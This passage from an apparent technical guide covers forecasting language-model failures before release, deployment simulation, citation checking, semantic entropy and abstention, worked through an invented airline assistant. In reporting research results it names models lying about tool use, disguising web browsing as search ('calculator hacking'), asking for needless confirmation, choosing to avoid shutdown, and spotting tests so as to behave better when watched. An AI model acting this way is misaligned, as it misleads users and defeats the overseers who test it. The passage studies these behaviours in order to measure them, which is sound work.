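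Later measurements of how much repeatable answers slow a server vary widely with the model, the chips and the workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. It also describes how attaching a number, called a seed, to a request makes the answer repeatable even at higher temperatures. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation cut a server's output of tokens per second by up to 74%. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server with 11 requests slowed from 931 to 415 tokens a second when one of them required a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

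The slowdown from making output repeatable is shrinking. Xin and colleagues fix only the choices that depend on the batch and keep the faster calculations, which adds 4% to 17% to the time per token when they tune the system for each load. The built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal per token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant computation into its own software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

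These modes do not always produce repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes. Three of the four gave identical results in every test with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches with Gemma3-4B, whether the researchers varied the batch, how the software divided up the prompt or its reuse of earlier calculations. They compared the raw numbers behind each token, so a mismatch did not necessarily change the text. They also point out that a program that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly repeatable.

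Some operators do not want repeatable answers. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and say operators can give consistency less weight or leave it out. Gond and colleagues designed their system to enforce repeatable answers only for requests that need them, so creative requests keep their variety and avoid most of the overhead.

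Leaving a measure out is reasonable if the operator decides before seeing the results. Otherwise the operator could drop whichever score looks bad. The conflict with creative work is smaller than the objection suggests, because outcome consistency compares whether runs succeed, not the text they produce. If success for a naming tool means "ten usable names, all different", the tool can suggest new names in every run and still score 1. Creative work does conflict with measures that compare an agent's actions step by step, and with batch-invariant computation, which fixes every word.

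The airline's assistant can likewise phrase the bereavement deadline differently each time, as long as the deadline is right. Paying for identical wording in every conversation would bring customers little benefit. LMSYS recommends repeatable answers mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The airline could use them to compare two versions of a system prompt, or to reproduce a reply that a customer has complained about.

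## Estimating failure rates in mass use before release

Running each task five times shows how consistent an assistant is, but it will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 independent conversations has about a 1% chance of containing such a failure, and a test of 100,000 has a 63% chance. The airline's million monthly conversations would contain ten on average. By the rule of three, the airline would need 300,000 test conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. Researchers have developed two other ways to estimate failure rates before release. One extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test, and the other replays past conversations with the new model.

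### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to that exact request shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers *n* requests once each, the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows it:

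aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose ten of the airline's 50,000 monthly refund messages each have a 1% chance of prompting a particular false promise, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. The ten risky messages alone give a 9.6% chance of at least one false promise, and the other 49,990 give a 4.9% chance. The combined chance is 14%. A forecast therefore has to estimate how risky the riskiest requests will be, including requests that nobody has sent yet.

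Jones and colleagues do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The largest values drawn from many different distributions tend towards one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of *S* is nearly a straight line at high scores:

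ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one request in *n* exceeds has S = 1/n, so

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of *n* requests.

Here is an invented example with two measured points instead of ten:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
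|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ ≈ 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ ≈ 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·²⁷ ≈ 5% | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the first two rows. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

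In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each request, then used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also extrapolated from typical requests by fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to a log-normal model of the probabilities.

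The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or about 250, for the log-normal baseline. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. That difference matters more than the average error, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But with an error of a factor of 50, a failure rate forecast at 1 in 10,000 could actually be 1 in 200. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20.

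The forecasts were much closer in a smaller test, which sampled many answers to each request and counted those that contained the key information. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but the test covered only one model and 10,000 requests.

In another experiment, which operators may find more relevant, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They used a small test to forecast how strongly the worst prompts would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards misaligned choices, such as avoiding being switched off. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the small test made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The experiment also used synthetic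 multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it writes freely.

The method depends on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. None of the forecasts extended beyond a thousand times the size of the test, and the test requests always came from the same source as the requests in the forecast.

### Measuring small probabilities

To fit the line, a tester needs elicitation probabilities, which may be very small. If the tester is worried about one particular answer, they can get its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. The airline could look up the probability that "after" follows "You can apply", if its supplier reveals these figures. Most failures can be worded in many ways, and for those the tester has to sample answers and count the failures.

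Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a test may need many answers to each request to reveal failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

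Their remedy is importance sampling. They use activation steering to make a version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample *k* answers from that version, and then correct for the change:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ [p_original(x) / p_steered(x)] · h(x)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the answer's weight, which is small if the original model would rarely have produced that answer. If half of 500 steered answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0001, the estimate is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely have contained no harmful ones.

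Importance sampling needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct sampling, and it also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so the rate measured for one wording is a poor estimate of the rate for another. An airline that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do the importance sampling.

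### The five steps of deployment simulation

Extrapolation needs a behaviour that the tester has already thought of and a supply of realistic requests. Deployment simulation takes the requests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
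2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each item, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and publish how far off the forecasts were.

Williams and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 and three of its successors, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files. They used a grading model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use.

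The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and improved the simulation afterwards. They froze the revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team later corrected two data errors, and both corrections made the method look worse.

### How good the forecasts were

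The simplest task was to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, using challenging prompts drawn from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate for one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

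The gap comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the challenging prompts seven out of ten, a difference of only two cases.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay as it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall (p = 0.66). It won for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine that changed less.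 These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows what the method can do, since a forecast that assumed unchanged rates would have missed the tripling in lying about tools. The last row shows the largest error. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. A developer who sees a large predicted change cannot tell from the forecast alone whether it is accurate.

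The search for new misbehaviour in step 3 has had little testing, because calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases. Their automated search would have found it before release, but they ran that search afterwards.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because people start asking different things. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. Any gap between these simulated replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. They then compared these simulated replies with the ones GPT-5.4 gave to messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the software are the same in both simulations, so any gap must come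 from the conversations.

Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software differed from the real service's, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because developers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Failure rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than they changed between models, so the newest conversations may give the best forecasts.

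OpenAI now uses the method routinely. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel. When GPT-5.5 replied to its own past conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the quality of the simulation. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. It therefore did not complete step 5, which makes the forecasts accountable, for that release.

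### Whether models can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classed 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

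A model that can spot a test may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that tool errors and other surprises prompt these remarks in both real and simulated conversations.

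Later results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so the comparison is rough, but Astra may well have noticed that something was artificial.

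Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates the main finding of the Astra simulation, that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This supports the finding, but OpenAI could only leave out tasks where a model wrote its awareness down, and it also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs in its own tests. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

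### Simulating the tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but a tester can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems. If an airline replayed a refund conversation with real tools, its new assistant might pay the refund a second time. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to other services.

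To check the realism, the researchers showed a judging model a real and a simulated run side by side and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds to do well on this test. In the later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, a different judge chose the simulated run about 42% of the time, so the simulations were good but still distinguishable from real runs.

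### Forecasts from public conversations

A regulator or university cannot repeat any of this without the developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People agreed to share them in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. The researchers had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

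Forecasts based on WildChat were usable but weaker than those based on recent private data. Williams and colleagues report average errors of a factor of 2.44 and 1.75, respectively. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. However, Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for other behaviours. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

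Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, a small increase compared with the one from using old conversations.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of them to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a grading model found anything wrong. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's set of artificial high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). The researchers suggest that the WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also shows in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. In the second case, neither ranking is much evidence about dangerous behaviour.

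### Rare failures, new uses and grader errors

OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, citing methods by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues. Until someone shows that this method works, finding rare and severe failures requires red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

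Both methods assume that future requests will resemble past ones. A new tool, a new kind of customer, or an attacker who studies the new model and adapts breaks that assumption. The simulation covers only a single reply, so it misses problems that build up over several turns, though in early trials simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Grader errors are harder to notice because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. False flags and missed failures affect both figures alike, so a successful check in step 5 shows that the developer can predict what its grader will flag, but the flags may still be wrong.

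### Forecasting the airline's failures

Suppose the airline wants to replace its assistant's model and has last month's 50,000 refund conversations. Staff remove the customers' names and booking numbers, and the new version rewrites each of the assistant's replies, given the conversation up to that point. A stand-in for the booking system returns the data recorded at the time and pays no refunds. The grader must use the policy that was in force on the day of the conversation, or it will mark correct replies as wrong. OpenAI replays one reply per conversation, which gives a failure rate per reply, but the airline replays them all because its tolerances are set per conversation.

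After staff have checked the flags, the new version has given wrong refund advice in 60 conversations. That seems comfortably below the tolerance of 100 a month. But the airline also replays the same conversations with the current version and finds 80 failures, although staff found 120 in the real conversations. The simulation evidently misses a third of them. If it misses the same share for the new version, the forecast should be

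120 × 60/80 = 90

which is only just within the tolerance. Chance alone could move a count of 60 by about 15 either way, and half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5. The airline can reasonably conclude that the new version is probably better than the old one, but not that it meets the tolerance.

Last month's conversations may also not cover a storm. The airline could separately replay conversations from last winter's worst week, and weight the two results by how much storm traffic it expects. For its first assistant, it would have no such conversations and would have to start from its human agents' chat logs. WildChat would be a poor substitute because few of its conversations are about airline refunds.

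The airline could use extrapolation to estimate whether the assistant reveals another passenger's booking more than once in a million conversations, which replaying a month of traffic will not settle. It would write 1,000 messages that might draw out someone else's booking, sample 100 replies to each using invented bookings, and fit a line to the ten riskiest. If fewer than ten messages produce a leak, it cannot fit the line and must sample more. Even with a good fit, the forecast could be off by a factor of about 20, the error Jones and colleagues found for aggregate risk. A forecast of one leak a month would then be compatible with 20 a month or one in 20 months. The ten riskiest messages would probably be more useful to the airline than the forecast, since its engineers could find out why they cause leaks.

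## Using sources, confidence estimates and abstention to reduce false outputs

The airline forecasts 90 wrong refund conversations a month, so close to its tolerance of 100 that it would want to reduce the number. A builder would usually start by giving the model better sources, then look for signs that an answer is doubtful, and then decide what to do with doubtful answers.

### From a question to a cited answer

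A model that relies only on its training cannot account for later changes. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in a law exam applied a legal doctrine that the US Supreme Court had overruled the month after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The airline could paste its refund policy into the system prompt, but probably not all its fare rules, baggage limits and partner airlines' conditions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds the relevant text for each question. The airline's software would:

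1. split the documents into passages and index them
2. search the index for passages that match the customer's question, either by shared words or by similar meaning
3. put the best few passages into the model's context
4. have the model write an answer that cites them
5. check that each cited passage supports the claim attached to it.

Good sources can make up for a model's small size. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of little-known people. Given the person's Wikipedia page, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. However, the researchers supplied the right page, which a real system would have to find itself.

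A search can return a passage that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked whether each US state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. A Westlaw tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it had found laws on deducting child support. A narrower search can miss relevant passages. STARA, a research tool tested in the same study, used keyword filters to save time and so missed laws with unusual wording.

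Outdated passages are harder to catch because they often match the question as well as current ones do. STARA reported a Michigan formula for weekly benefits that is still printed in the state's code but applies only to claims before October 2000. The airline should store each policy's start and end dates and have the software filter by date. Deleting old policies would be simpler, but a customer who bought a ticket last year may still be entitled to last year's terms.

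A model can misreport a passage even when it has the right one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that a Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held.

### Legal research tools since 2024

Legal research is a good test of retrieval because some vendors promised that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The tools gave false statements or false citations in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The vendors have since updated or replaced those products, but the newer ones still make mistakes. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West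 and Lexis AI?*, though one brief isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Later tests measure different things, so they do not show a trend. LLRX describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks with a retrieval tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview (which had no retrieval), or with no AI. Work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. The trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two tools also differed in other ways.

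LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports on a test of 210 legal research questions. Three specialist tools were 79% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT was 80% accurate and lawyers were 71% accurate. ChatGPT had web search, which is also a form of retrieval. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

Afane and colleagues tested LexisNexis's and Westlaw's tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. LexisNexis's tool answered 64% correctly and Westlaw's 58%, while always answering yes would have scored about 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, perhaps partly because its 300-character input limit forced the researchers to cut the background to each question. LexisNexis's tool missed 71% of the laws on the official list.

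STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to develop, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they found that 135 of its 181 apparent false positives were real laws that government lawyers had overlooked. They did not recheck the commercial tools in full, so the comparison favours STARA. On three sample questions, however, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct. STARA also takes about 3.3 hours to process one question across all fifty states, while vendors of the commercial tools promise results in minutes.

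The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested combinations of two search methods and four models on EU data-protection law and a French-language civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. Replacing word-based search with meaning-based search raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20% to 36%, but lowered Mixtral's rate on the civil code from 41% to 14%. The airline would have to compare search methods on its own documents.

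Das and colleagues also report how many answers contradicted their sources, but these figures are hard to interpret. For several systems, they are higher than the combined figures for contradicted and unsupported claims, which should be impossible under the definitions given.

Customers' questions can also contain mistakes, such as "How do I use my 90 days to claim?" Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on such questions. The tools tested by Magesh and colleagues, however, were most accurate on them. Neither result reliably predicts how the airline's own assistant will handle them.

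### Checking that citations support the claims

A working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches and then checked the citations. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

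As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150 and the models searched more, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which is a reason for the airline to retrieve a few good passages rather than many.

The absolute rates may be too pessimistic because the software counted uncertain cases as failures. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the citation may have been intended only for the last one. Results vary between tests as well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

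Newer models rarely seem to invent sources, but they still misreport real ones. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five of seven research agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cited only papers that exist when asked for measurements of a heart protein. However, Opus 4.8 got only 39.9% of the extracted data right, and GPT-5.5 got 37.1%.

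An operator can automatically check whether a source supports a claim by using an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Chen and colleagues found that such models matched or beat larger language models at scoring claims against a source. They report that entailment models use more than 100 times less computation, although their own estimates for a single run imply about 30 times less than the model they name. Both figures are low enough for the airline to check every refund reply, but the check cannot detect that a policy is outdated.

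### Estimating confidence

When no passage confirms or refutes an answer, the operator needs another sign that it may be wrong. The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, although this worked poorly in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Better prompts help somewhat. Chen and colleagues got better results by asking for numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts and by averaging several responses, but asking the model to reason first did not reliably help.

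Other methods use the model's behaviour instead of its own assessment. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared four of them on 30 combinations of models and question sets:

| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when shown its answer beside alternatives | 0.698 |
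| Naive entropy | How much repeated answers differ in wording | 0.691 |
| Activation probe | Patterns in the model's internal values | 0.687 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores would give 0.5. Even semantic entropy put about one pair in five in the wrong order. The models tested were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

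An activation probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal values whether an answer is right. To train it, a developer records these values for many answers and marks each answer right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer and almost no extra computation, and it can in principle spot errors that the model repeats every time. But the probe did worse when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. A company that rents its model, such as an airline, also usually has no access to the internal values.

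### Semantic entropy on one refund question

To calculate semantic entropy, the software asks the same question several times with random sampling switched on and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p · ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Here are ten invented answers to a customer who has already flown to a funeral and asks whether the bereavement fare is still available:

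| Meaning | Answers | p | −p · ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, you had to apply before travelling | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Yes, within 90 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Yes, within 30 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 (about 2.30). *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by this maximum, which gives a score of 0.39 here. The airline would probably send this question to staff.

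The score describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the assistant is about to send the majority answer or the one about 30 days. The airline should therefore also check which group the outgoing reply belongs to.

Now suppose the search has found last year's policy and all ten answers say "within 90 days". The answers form one group, so *p* is 1 and the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect errors a model makes consistently. Retrieval can make this worse, because a model that would otherwise have guessed differently each time may repeat the same wrong answer from an outdated passage.

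Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share with zero entropy could be higher, since differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

Rewording the question between samples may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next. To catch an error that recurs under every wording, the airline needs a correct outside source, a probe trained on similar errors, or a person.

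The grouping can also fail. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so reported uncertainty where there was none. "90 days" and "three months" could cause the same error. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Generating ten answers to each of the airline's 50,000 monthly refund questions would mean 500,000 answers a month, plus the comparisons between them.

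### Choosing when to abstain

A confidence score reduces errors only if the assistant does something different when the score is low. The assistant should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *R*/*E*, where *R* is the cost of a referral and *E* is the full cost of a wrong answer, including the staff time it will need anyway. For refund advice, *R* is C$8 and *E* is C$820, which gives the threshold of about 99% calculated earlier.

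A raw score of 0.99 rarely means a 99% chance of being right. The airline therefore has to mark a sample of answers and see how accurate they are above each possible threshold. The results might look like this for 50,000 refund questions a month:

| Share answered (coverage) | Accuracy of answers | Wrong answers | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 1,000 | 0 | C$820,000 |
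| 90% | 99.5% | 225 | 5,000 | C$224,500 |
| 80% | 99.8% | 80 | 10,000 | C$145,600 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 30 | 20,000 | C$184,600 |

Answering 80% of questions is the cheapest option shown and keeps wrong answers below 100 a month. Lowering the share answered from 90% to 80% prevents 145 errors and adds 5,000 referrals, or about 34 referrals for each error prevented. That is worthwhile because one error costs as much as 102 referrals. Lowering it further to 60% is not worthwhile because preventing each error takes 200 more referrals.

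However, 10,000 referrals is a fifth of all refund questions, and the airline also wanted to refer no more than 5% of the questions its policy plainly answers. No threshold in the table meets both limits unless most of the referred questions are ones the policy doesn't plainly answer. Otherwise, the airline would need better sources or a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

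Frequent abstention does little to reduce false outputs if the system abstains on the wrong questions. In the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of queries. It still hallucinated on about 17% and answered 19% accurately. Its response rate was low because its document collection was small, not because it could detect its own errors.

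### Filtering out doubtful claims

Abstention discards a whole reply even if only one sentence is doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing the doubtful claims and keeping the rest. Their method, conformal filtering, sets the cut-off from marked examples:

1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will receive, and have the model answer them.
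2. Split each answer into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people mark it true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This is the answer's score.
4. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error limit and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. In new answers, remove every claim below that cut-off.

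For example, an answer about bereavement fares might contain two true claims with confidence 0.95 and 0.90, a false one with 0.60 and another true one with 0.40. Removing the false claim requires a cut-off just above 0.60, which also removes the true claim at 0.40.

With 99 marked answers and an error limit of 10%, the position is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee is

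P(every claim kept in a new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α = 90%

This holds if the new and marked answers are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the threshold is high enough to remove all the answer's false claims.

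The 90% guarantee is an average over random sets of marked examples and random new questions, so it may not hold for each type of question. If a tenth of the questions were about refunds, the guarantee would still hold with 45% of refund answers and 95% of the others fully correct. It also applies to whole answers rather than to single claims, so an answer fails if it keeps even one false claim.

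Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by counting how many of five further answers contained it. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and the method kept around half of the claims. For general questions, correctness rose by about 15 points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. The results varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each half contained only 25 answers.

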